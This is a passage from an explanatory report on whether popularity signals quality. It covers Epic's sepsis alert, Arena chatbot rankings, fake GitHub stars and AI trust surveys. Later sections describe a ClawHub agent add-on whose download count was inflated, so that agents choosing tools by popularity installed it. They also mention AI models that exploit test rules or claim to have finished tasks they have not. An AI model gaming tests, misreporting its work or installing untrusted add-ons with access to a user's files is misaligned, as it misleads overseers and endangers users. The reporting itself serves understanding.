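The model raised an alert for 181 patients, 22 of whom had sepsis, so staff would check about eight patients to find one case. If they rechecked patients every time the score crossed the alert threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 checks to find one case. The model missed 45 of the 67 patients with sepsis, about two thirds.

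An alert could have made the most difference to the 5 patients whom the model flagged and who got antibiotics late. The researchers emphasised that these were 7% of all sepsis patients, but they were also about a fifth of those treated late. The model therefore did better than the 7% figure suggests, though 159 false alarms is a lot for 5 patients who might have benefited.

MedCity News (2021) quoted a clinician who saw sepsis warnings two or three times a day, including one for a patient whose lung disease explained the symptoms. He thought the warnings distressed nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

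### Why the vendor's figures were higher

Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals bill differently and clinicians miss cases. He said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but it used a definition he considered imprecise.

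Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so the score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study that used only data from before sepsis patients received any treatment or test. On those data, the model did no better than a coin toss. A doctor who orders a test and then sees an alert may take the alert as a second opinion when it partly reflects her own suspicion, as a naive player in the urn game mistakes copied guesses for new evidence.

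### Copying or bundling

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis alert before any outsider had tested it. This looks like herding, though hospitals also had reasons to switch it on that were unrelated to other hospitals' opinions of it.

The Epic sepsis alert spread before outside testing mainly because it was bundled with a records system that, according to the University of Michigan, 56% of hospitals and health systems already used. A rival tool would have needed its own contract and a connection to the records. The Michigan researchers blamed easy integration and loose federal regulation for the spread.

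Since 2017, Epic has also paid hospitals to adopt its recommended features through an "honor roll" programme. The programme required a sepsis prediction model, but hospitals could use a rival's or build their own. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it did not charge for its sepsis model (*Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, 2021). The news site STAT found that incentives for adopting Epic's algorithms had reached $1 million for some health systems. Glenn Cohen, who directs a health law centre at Harvard, objected that Epic might boast of adoption rates it had paid for. In 2026, one Louisiana health system received $755,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*.

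The US government added pressure by judging hospitals on their sepsis rates. Managers who had to show that their hospital was acting on sepsis could switch on an alert it already had.

Survey data fit the bundling explanation. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2025 survey answers from 2,203 hospitals. Among hospitals similar in size, ownership, finances and other respects, those with Epic's records system were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI, software that estimates risks such as sepsis or readmission. Among hospitals that used it, Epic customers were 39 points more likely to get it from their records vendor. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found a similar 21-point gap in the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

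Belonging to a multi-hospital system mattered even more, adding 24 points in the 2025 data. In such systems a head office may decide once for many hospitals, so the number of hospitals can overstate how many separate judgements led to the tool's popularity. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the newer version of its model, but they belonged to only 95 organisations.

These surveys don't rule out herding, because they covered predictive AI in general and hospitals that choose Epic may be more interested in such tools anyway. Hospitals could also have copied each other earlier, when they chose a records system. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper on Epic's market power, points to prohibitively high switching costs. A hospital that bought Epic's records system because its neighbours had would have got the sepsis alert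 without copying anyone's opinion of it.

Adoption dates could help show whether hospitals copied each other or used the sepsis alert because it was bundled with Epic's software. If they were copying, each hospital should have become more likely to use a sepsis tool once its neighbours did, even if it ran another company's records system and had to buy the tool separately. If bundling was responsible, adoption should cluster around Epic's software releases and payment deadlines, regardless of what neighbouring hospitals did. The survey questions that Richwine and colleagues reprint cover what a hospital uses and who built it, but not when the hospital started using it or whom it consulted. Minutes of the committees that approved the alert would also help, since they might record whether anyone cited other hospitals' use as a reason.

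Bundling seems the better explanation on present evidence, with popularity perhaps making an easy decision feel safe.

### A new version, with the old one still running

Epic replied in 2021 that Michigan had set a low alert level, suited to a rapid response team that wants to review many possible cases, and had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do first. It also said that customers could see the full formula. A higher alert level would have cut false alarms, but the model, which caught only a third of cases, would then have caught even fewer. It also would not have changed the area under the curve of 0.63, which summarises performance across all alert levels. Epic's point about tuning was stronger, and the company acted on it.

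In October 2022, STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic was adopting a more common definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients. Epic released version 2 the following month.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies of the original model, covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients. The combined area under the curve was 0.65, and individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Nine of the sites came from a single study, which found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

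Version 2 of the sepsis model is more accurate than the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had trained it on its own records. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures. The researchers also ran the original model silently on the same patients. When both versions were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of version 2's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the original's.

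Staff might not notice the improvement, because nurses see the false alarms but have no easy way to count the sepsis cases the model misses. At Michigan, the 60% setting would produce about 188 alerts per 1,000 patients and catch 25 of 41 sepsis cases. In the 2021 study, the original model produced 181 alerts per 1,000 patients and caught 22 of 67 cases. The studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but about one alert in eight was correct in both.

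Version 2 also can't make reliable predictions in the first hour of a visit without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the setting that catches 60% of the other cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

Hospitals responded unevenly. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained of too many during the first wave of COVID-19, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. STAT wrote in *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* (2026) that doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off. Yet all four health systems in the 2026 study, including Michigan, were using the original model for live alerts until they switched to version 2. Michigan switched in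 November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their results.

Total use does not seem to have fallen either, though the counts may not be strictly comparable. Epic counted 170 customers in 2021. In May 2025, as Dutta and colleagues note, it reported 125 organisations on the original version and 78 on the new one. In August, more than 100 were still on the original.

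This resembles lock-in, since the correcting evidence was public and hospitals had years to respond to it. But the figures measure reliance, and lock-in as defined here concerns trust. Doctors who ignored the alerts already trusted them less, even though the software kept running. A hospital may also keep a model that did poorly in outside tests because replacing it takes staff time, or because its own checks found that the model works reasonably well there.

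### The case for switching it on early

Some hospitals would have been right to trust Epic's figures. In the 2026 comparison, the original model's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the best site matched the performance Epic had advertised. Sepsis is common and deadly, the tool was free, and waiting for an outside study would have delayed help for patients if the tool worked.

Epic told Becker's that sepsis mortality also dropped, by 22% at Prisma Health in South Carolina and by 7% at Yale, after they adopted the model. Healthcare Innovation gave the Prisma figure as 4%. The two Prisma figures would agree if mortality fell from about 18% to 14%, a drop of four percentage points, or 22%. Deaths can also fall because a hospital that installs an alert starts paying more attention to sepsis in other ways, so these figures are weaker evidence about the model than they appear to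 be.

An early adopter could not tell from another hospital's experience how well the alert would work for its own patients. Even a sound test at one hospital is a poor guide to another. To catch 60% of cases with version 2, Michigan needed an alert level of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have caught far fewer cases.

A hospital can test a sepsis model without exposing patients to bad alerts. Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, trained version 2 of Epic's model on its own records and ran it for more than five months in 2024 with the scores hidden from clinicians. Dutta and colleagues compared the scores with patients' outcomes in 198,494 encounters. The area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. At one balanced setting, the model caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to check about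 nine patients for each case caught. The area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected. The health system had these results before deciding whether to use the tool.

### Who tests now

More hospitals now report doing their own checks. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from the US government's health technology office (ONC), found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy in 2024. It also found that 71% had evaluated all or most of them, up from 63% a year earlier. An earlier analysis in the journal *Health Affairs*, summarised by Healthcare Dive in 2025, found that 61% tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias.

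Testing is less common at the hospitals that might need it most. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that built their own tools were more likely to test them than those that used their records vendor's. Richer hospitals and those in larger systems were also more likely to test. In an editorial on the 2021 study, doctors from the University of California, San Francisco, and Kaiser Permanente argued that health systems should employ data scientists to evaluate such models, but a small rural hospital may not be able to afford one.

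Hospital executives answered the survey, and their answers don't show how thorough the tests were. In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had built their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. The published figures also don't cover what hospitals did when a tool failed the test.

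## Chatbot rankings and download counts as measures of quality

A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients before putting it into use. Someone choosing a chatbot can't easily run a similar test, but they can look up a public ranking based on other people's comparisons. The best-known ranking began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Like a user count, its ranking combines the choices of many people, but these people choose without knowing what others chose or which company made the chatbot.

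### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question, and two AI models answer it side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor votes for one, calls it a tie or says both are bad. Arena picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that visitors therefore can't judge a model by its reputation.

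Arena rates chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. This is fairer than counting wins, because some chatbots face stronger opponents than others. The method assigns each chatbot a strength, and the chance that one beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the predicted odds.

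According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking in the third week of November 2026 with 1,527 points. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 22nd with 1,488. The 39-point gap corresponds to odds of 10^(39/400), or 1.25 to 1, in favour of Gemini 4 Carbon, so its expected share of votes against Kimi K3 is 1.25/2.25, or 55.6%. The table shows the same calculation for other opponents and leaves out ties.

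| Opponent of Gemini 4 Carbon | Rank | Rating | Gap | Expected share of votes for Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1,503 | 24 | 53.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 1,488 | 39 | 55.6% |
| An imaginary weaker model | – | 1,327 | 200 | 76.0% |

Voters would choose the 22nd-ranked model over the first about 44 times in 100, so a gap of 21 places reflects a much smaller difference in preference than it appears to. Some neighbouring models are too close to rank reliably. In the September edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the leader scored 1,507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and the runner-up scored 1,505 ± 4. Arena now publishes the best and worst rank each model could have within these margins, and treats models whose ranges overlap as tied.

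### Preference and accuracy

A vote records which answer the visitor liked better. A tenant who asks what a clause in a rental contract means may well vote for the wrong answer if it is easier to follow. When both answers are wrong, a vote for the better one still raises its model's rating.

Voters tend to prefer models that score well on tests with checkable answers, but among the leading models, voter rankings and test scores can differ. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth in the November ranking with 1,511 points, eight more than Claude Fable 5.2, so voters would be expected to choose it over Fable about 51% of the time. But Artificial Analysis, an independent tester whose Intelligence Index combines results from many benchmarks, gave Fable 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026) and Muse Wonder 44 in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026).

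An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can become more likeable without becoming more accurate. The researchers trained three versions of a small model, varying the share of training material that came from Arena conversations. They compared each version with a rival model on 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with another AI model judging in place of the voters. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

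| Share of training material from Arena | Wins against the rival | Correct on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while exam results fell slightly. The experiment used an AI judge and one small model, so it shows only that a win rate can rise without an improvement in exam results.

Voters reward longer answers, among other things. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the ranking, added the length and formatting of each answer to the rating calculation to remove their effect on each model's rating. Length had about eight times the effect of the next strongest feature, the number of lists. After this adjustment, the top model stayed first, but Grok-2-mini fell from sixth place to 18th, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth.

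LMSYS cautioned that a longer answer may be a better one, for example because it explains its reasoning. If so, the adjusted ranking gives some models less credit than they deserve. LMSYS could have settled this only by randomly showing voters longer or shorter versions of the same answer, which it said it hoped to do.

Tone also affects rankings. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emojis and to how positive an answer sounded. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The analysis can't isolate the effect of flattery, because flattering and merely cheerful answers would both count as positive.

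An experimental version of Llama 4 caused a dispute in April 2025, when it reached second place on LMArena's chatbot ranking. Users noticed that the official release lacked the ranked version's chatty, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. He also quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who later said on a podcast that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. People who chose Llama 4 because of its second-place ranking got a different model from the one voters had rated.

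A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In the 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who started voting in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who started in 2023. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change in 2024.

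Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model of August 2024 would have scored 78% against a typical one of May 2023, a gap of about 220 rating points. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end, so voters' standards apparently rose about as fast as the models improved. Comparisons are therefore a steadier measure than satisfaction, which could fall for a chatbot that hasn't changed.

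### Private tests and unequal data

Singh and colleagues also criticised how Arena ran the ranking. Most of them worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks, and they say their experience submitting models prompted the study. They found that some companies tested many unreleased models under code names and published a score only for the one they later released. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such models from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and ten from Google.

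If a company tests several variants of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will partly reflect lucky votes, even if all the variants are equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

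Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about how much a developer gains by testing several variants of a model. In one passage, their paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the simulation's results depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It also noted that the margins of error for two identical copies of a model overlapped.

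Arena is right about the simulation, and the gap between the two figures is a sign of the problem. But 11 points is not negligible in a ranking this crowded. It would raise a model's expected share against an equal opponent only from 50% to 51.6%, but in November 2026 it would have lifted a model from joint 18th place to level with the one in tenth. The overlapping margins don't answer the criticism either, because the criticism is that companies can pick a winner from differences that are only noise.

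If Arena pooled 3,000 early votes with 27,000 later ones, an 11-point bonus from luck would shrink to about one point. An advantage from real differences between variants would last, because voters would go on preferring the chosen one. Arena considers this a benefit, since it helps companies find their best model. That is a good argument if "best" means the model people like most. But for a tenant who needs a correct reading of a contract, a model selected from 27 for its appeal to voters may be no better than the other 26.

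The other criticism was about data, because a company can learn what people ask when its model takes part in a vote. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. Arena objected that open models had received 40.9% and that the critics had left out models such as Llama. Singh and colleagues had counted another 41 fully open-source models separately, with 8.9% of the data, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. By their estimates, Google and OpenAI together received about as much data as the makers of all 124 open models.

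The data are more useful because visitors repeat some questions. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025, so a company that has seen one month's questions has seen some of the next month's. Arena pointed out that the training experiment, which Singh and colleagues cited as evidence of this benefit, had not used human voters. It also said that any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI.

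Arena adopted some of the critics' suggestions but not the central one. As of April 2026, its rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let companies test several variants and receive the results privately. If a company then releases one of them, Arena marks that variant's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and adjusts the calculation so that showing some models more often doesn't bias their ratings.

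More money now depends on Arena's ranking. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major AI developer uses it and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena therefore makes its money from companies that it ranks. This doesn't show that the ranking is biased. The company has published some of its votes and its ranking software, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes, so outsiders can check part of the ranking. They can't recalculate all of it or see the scores of variants that companies tested and dropped.

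In the same month, Arena added a ranking for some failures that voters may overlook. It covers whether a model does things the user did not ask for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. Claude Fable was ninth in the preliminary results, and several OpenAI models were near the top.

### What a blind vote adds

Despite these problems, a blind vote is much better evidence of quality than a download. Suppose 55.6% of people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's, as with Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3. If 1,000 people vote separately without knowing which chatbot is which, a majority will pick the less-liked one only about one time in 5,000. If the same people instead choose one after another, see the earlier choices, and reason like the careful players in the urn game, the crowd settles on the less-liked chatbot 39% of the time.

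Banerjee recommended that the first few diners in his restaurant example choose without seeing what others chose. Arena's design is similar, but all of its voters choose this way. Each vote adds a private signal that other votes haven't influenced. Unlike a cumulative download count, the rating can also fall.

The voters also ask their own questions. A fixed test covers only what its writers thought to ask, and a company can train a model on the questions once they are public. IT之家 reports that AI developers found in 2026 that their models could score highly by exploiting a test's rules without having the ability it was meant to measure. Arena's questions change constantly, so they are harder to prepare for, although the repeated questions show that preparation is possible.

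The questions on Arena still come from people who like to compare chatbots. Singh and colleagues say the users lean towards software developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limited questions to 12,000 characters at the time, which is too short to include many rental contracts in full.

Blind voting stops voters from copying one another, but it does not correct errors they share. If most people mistake long, confident answers for correct ones, more votes will only make the ranking more certain to favour length and confidence. Readers can still count the ranking twice if they also treat user numbers as evidence of quality, because a high ranking prompts sign-ups.

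### Stars and downloads that nobody earned

People can also fake download counts. The music experimenters had to build their own site to study the effects of false popularity, but sellers now offer it on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Users there can give a project a star, and other programmers often look at the number of stars when deciding which code to use.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched five and a half years of GitHub records for accounts that starred a single project and then did nothing more, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. They found about six million suspected fake stars, and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them. At the peak in July 2024, these projects made up about one in six of those that received at least 50 stars that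 month. Fake stars were no more than about 1% of all stars in any month.

The method can flag a project wrongly, so the flagged projects are only suspected cases. But 90% of them had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that most of the suspicions were correct. He and colleagues infer from their names that most of the missing projects were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. In a sample of the flagged projects still on GitHub, AI projects were the largest group after spam and malware.

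Fake stars didn't work very well as advertising. When a project's real stars rose by 1% in one month, its new real stars rose by about 0.36% the next. For a 1% rise in fake stars, the figure was 0.07%, and after two months fake stars were associated with slightly fewer real stars. The fake stars may not have caused this, because someone who buys stars may also run a project badly. Fake stars may have worked poorly because programmers can look at other signs, such as whether anyone reports faults or contributes code. Malware can succeed in much less time, however. About 84% of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days, which is long enough if a few people install the program.

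AI agents, which are chatbots that can carry out tasks on a user's computer, have created another market of this kind. One of them, OpenClaw, has a public registry called ClawHub where people download add-ons. In February 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a test add-on there and inflated its download count to more than 4,000, according to ClawSouls, a blog about such agents. It became the registry's most downloaded add-on, and developers in seven countries ran it. An add-on can use the agent's access to its user's files and accounts, so a malicious one could have done serious harm.

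The next month *Hijacking trust*, from the security company Silverfort, described a similar weakness that let its researchers push any add-on to first place. VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill* notes that users of such registries often take a high download count as proof that a program is safe. O'Reilly's test is consistent with that, but it doesn't show how many people would have installed the add-on if its count had been low.

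Genuine popularity may still be a sign of safety. In March 2026 Rotifer, which makes a scanner for these add-ons, found no critical faults in the 50 most downloaded, while an earlier scan of the whole registry had found them in 12%. The two scans used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but Rotifer's explanation that popular add-ons attract more scrutiny is plausible, and 28 of the 50 had passed a review. In another check, Rotifer reported that an automated analysis had marked 17 of the top 50 as suspicious, and that the first and third most downloaded were no longer available. A review is a better sign of an add-on's safety than its download count.

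Agents can also choose tools by popularity. Rankiteo's *OpenClaw* reports that when users told their agents to find the best tool for a job such as managing email, the agents consulted ClawHub's ranking and favoured the add-on with the inflated count. Each installation then added a genuine download to the false ones. OpenClaw closed the loophole within 24 hours of Silverfort's report, so outsiders can no longer raise the count that way. But even an accurate count would include downloads by agents that chose an add-on because of its count.

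## What surveys show about use and trust

Download counts show how many people took a product, while surveys can show what they think of it. If widespread use makes people trust AI, users should trust it more than non-users do, the most widely used systems should be the most trusted, and trust should grow as use spreads. Surveys from 2024 to 2026 leave little doubt that users trust AI more than non-users do. The most widely used chatbot also has the most people who trust it, but largely because more people have heard of it. In 17 countries where researchers repeated their questions after two years, trust fell while use rose.

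### Trust and having heard of a system

*Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) is based on a survey of 12,217 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The polling company YouGov ran the survey online between 5 June and 15 July 2025 for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Respondents said how much, in general, they trusted or distrusted 13 generative AI tools, programs that produce text or images on request.

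On average across the six countries, 29% of people trusted ChatGPT, 18% Google's Gemini, 12% Microsoft's Copilot, 12% Meta AI (the assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram) and 3% Anthropic's Claude. Trust seems to follow popularity, as ChatGPT also had by far the most users. However, these percentages include people who had never heard of a system and so couldn't say they trusted it, which was 93% of people in Claude's case. The last two columns of the table therefore count only people who knew each system.

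| System | Used it in the last week | Had heard of it | Trusted it, of everyone | Trusted it, of those who had heard of it | Distrusted it, of those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22% | 73% | 29% | 40% | 23% |
| Gemini | 11% | 50% | 18% | 36% | 22% |
| Meta AI | 9% | 46% | 12% | 26% | 33% |
| Copilot | 6% | 32% | 12% | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 2% | 20% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
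| Grok | 2% | 15% | 4% | 27% | 40% |
| Claude | 1% | 7% | 3% | 43% | 14% |

Awareness accounts for most of ChatGPT's lead over Copilot and Gemini. If 73% of people had heard of Copilot and the share of them who trusted it stayed the same, 27% of everyone would trust it, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink from 17 points to 2. Under the same assumptions, its lead over Gemini would shrink from 11 points to 3. Its lead over Meta AI would shrink only from 17 points to 10, because people who know Meta AI are less inclined to trust it.

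This calculation favors the smaller systems, because people who know an obscure chatbot are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than average, and those who hear of it later may like it less. Claude's 43% is the highest figure in its column but also the least certain. About 850 respondents had heard of Claude, which is a reasonable sample, but the published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so 3% out of 7% could be anything from 33% to 54%.

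Meta AI had more weekly users than Copilot, but more people distrusted it than trusted it, by 4 points, while more people trusted Copilot than distrusted it, by 5 points. Meta and Microsoft both build their assistants into products that people already use, so having many users who never decided to adopt the assistant doesn't easily explain the difference. Opinions of the company behind each assistant may explain it, though the survey didn't test this.

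Among people who had heard of both chatbots, ChatGPT was not meaningfully more trusted than Copilot, even though it had almost four times as many weekly users. Its lead was no more than two points, and Simon and colleagues ignore differences that small because YouGov draws its respondents from people who sign up for online surveys, not from a random sample. Popularity can still increase the number of people who trust a chatbot by making more people aware of it, but that is a weaker effect than persuading people who already know it.

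Almost four in ten people who had heard of ChatGPT said they neither trusted nor distrusted it, or that they didn't know. The shares for Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI were about the same. A popularity cue might sway these people most easily, since they have no view of their own.

### Trust in ChatGPT and trust in "AI"

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The survey covered 47 countries, with at least 1,001 people in each, and ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. Participants said how willing they were to trust AI in general and in three applications: generative tools, healthcare and human resources. The researchers worked at the University of Melbourne with funding from the accountancy firm KPMG.

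Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The University of Melbourne's summary of the study, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, opens by describing more than half of people as unwilling to trust AI, which is true only if the 19% count as unwilling.

Six of the 47 countries also appear in the Reuters Institute's survey, so the table compares the two sets of answers. The last column comes from Gillespie and colleagues, and the others come from Simon and colleagues, about six months later.

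| Country | Used any generative AI in the last week | Trusted ChatGPT, of everyone | Trusted ChatGPT, of those who had heard of it | Willing to trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 51% | 37% | 54% | 46% |
| United States | 36% | 27% | 37% | 41% |
| Denmark | 34% | 32% | 41% | 41% |
| United Kingdom | 28% | 20% | 27% | 42% |
| France | 27% | 27% | 35% | 33% |
| Japan | 26% | 31% | 44% | 28% |

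Across the six countries, the correlation between weekly use and trust in ChatGPT among people who knew it is 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This correlation depends on Argentina and drops to about 0.1 without it. Japan had the fewest weekly users and the second-highest trust, while the UK had slightly more users than Japan and the lowest trust.

The two surveys also differ on which countries trust AI. Of the six countries, Britain had the least trust when Simon and colleagues asked about ChatGPT, but the most after Argentina when Gillespie and colleagues asked about AI. Japan was near the top for ChatGPT, but of all 47 countries in the AI survey, only Finland had less trust. It is more likely that people were answering about different things than that both countries changed so much in half a year. A Japanese respondent might think well of a tool that helps with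 emails and still be uneasy about whatever the word "AI" brings to mind.

Part of the difference arises because Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to a system. They asked whether people would rely on an AI system's output and whether they would share personal information with it, so someone who expects accurate answers but doesn't want to hand over medical records would score low. When they asked separately about performance, 65% of people thought AI systems could provide accurate and reliable output, and 52% thought them safe and ethically sound. This report uses "trust" to mean the expectation that a system will perform well, and 65% is a better estimate of that than 46%.

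Trust also varied by application, with people more willing to trust AI in healthcare (52%) than in human resources (42%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people trust doctors. If so, some apparent trust in AI is trust in the professionals who use it, and the number of AI users would not explain that trust.

### Trust fell while use rose

Gillespie and colleagues had asked many of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two years later, far more people in those countries were using AI at work, and trust had gone down.

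| Average of 17 countries | Late 2022 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| Think AI systems are trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |

Willingness to rely on AI declined in 12 of the 17 countries. It fell from 43% to 21% in Japan and from 67% to 53% in Brazil. Excitement about AI rose in South Korea, however, from 57% to 75%.

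These figures are consistent with the finding that users trust AI more than non-users. For example, if half of people used AI in the first survey, and 64% of users and 40% of non-users were willing to rely on it, the overall figure would be 52%. If two years later 67% of people used AI, but only 50% of users and 29% of non-users were willing to rely on it, the overall figure would be 43%. Users would be more trusting than non-users in both years, even though trust had fallen in both groups and overall.

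Average trust among users can fall without anyone changing their mind if doubtful people start using AI. Their adoption alone can't lower the average for the whole population, which already includes them. So unless the samples differed in some other way, a good number of people in these countries became less willing to rely on AI.

Gillespie and colleagues think trust fell because people who used the new tools found out what they get wrong. That is plausible, and it would be good news, since it would mean that experience corrects excessive trust. But they didn't follow the same individuals over time, so they can't show that trust fell among the people who used AI most. Coverage of fake images or job losses could have lowered trust among people who never used a chatbot. Respondents may also have understood the question differently. In 2022 "AI systems" might have brought to mind film recommendations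 and navigation apps, and by late 2024 it brought to mind ChatGPT. Some of the decline may come from this change in what people were rating.

Between 2025 and 2026, use of generative AI rose without a change in people's comfort with AI-made news. In 2025, Simon and colleagues found that 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The figure was still 12% a year later, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the next edition of their report on a research-notes site. Over the same year, the share of people who used generative AI every week rose from 34% to 51%. If familiarity with chatbots makes people more comfortable with AI in general, that comfort had not yet extended to AI-made news.

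Surveys differ on whether people who know more about AI trust it more. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with more AI literacy were more trusting, but they measured literacy by asking people about their training, how much they knew about AI and how well they could use it. Half of respondents said their knowledge was limited, while three in five said they could use AI effectively. In 2026, the Reuters Institute's researchers instead gave people true-or-false questions drawn from a set of 52. By fg-zettelkasten's account, people with better scores had heard of more AI tools, but once the researchers allowed for the number of tools people had heard of, those with better scores used AI slightly less and trusted it slightly less. Knowledge of AI's limitations accounted for this. Self-ratings may measure confidence more than knowledge, which would explain why people who rate themselves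 highly trust AI more.

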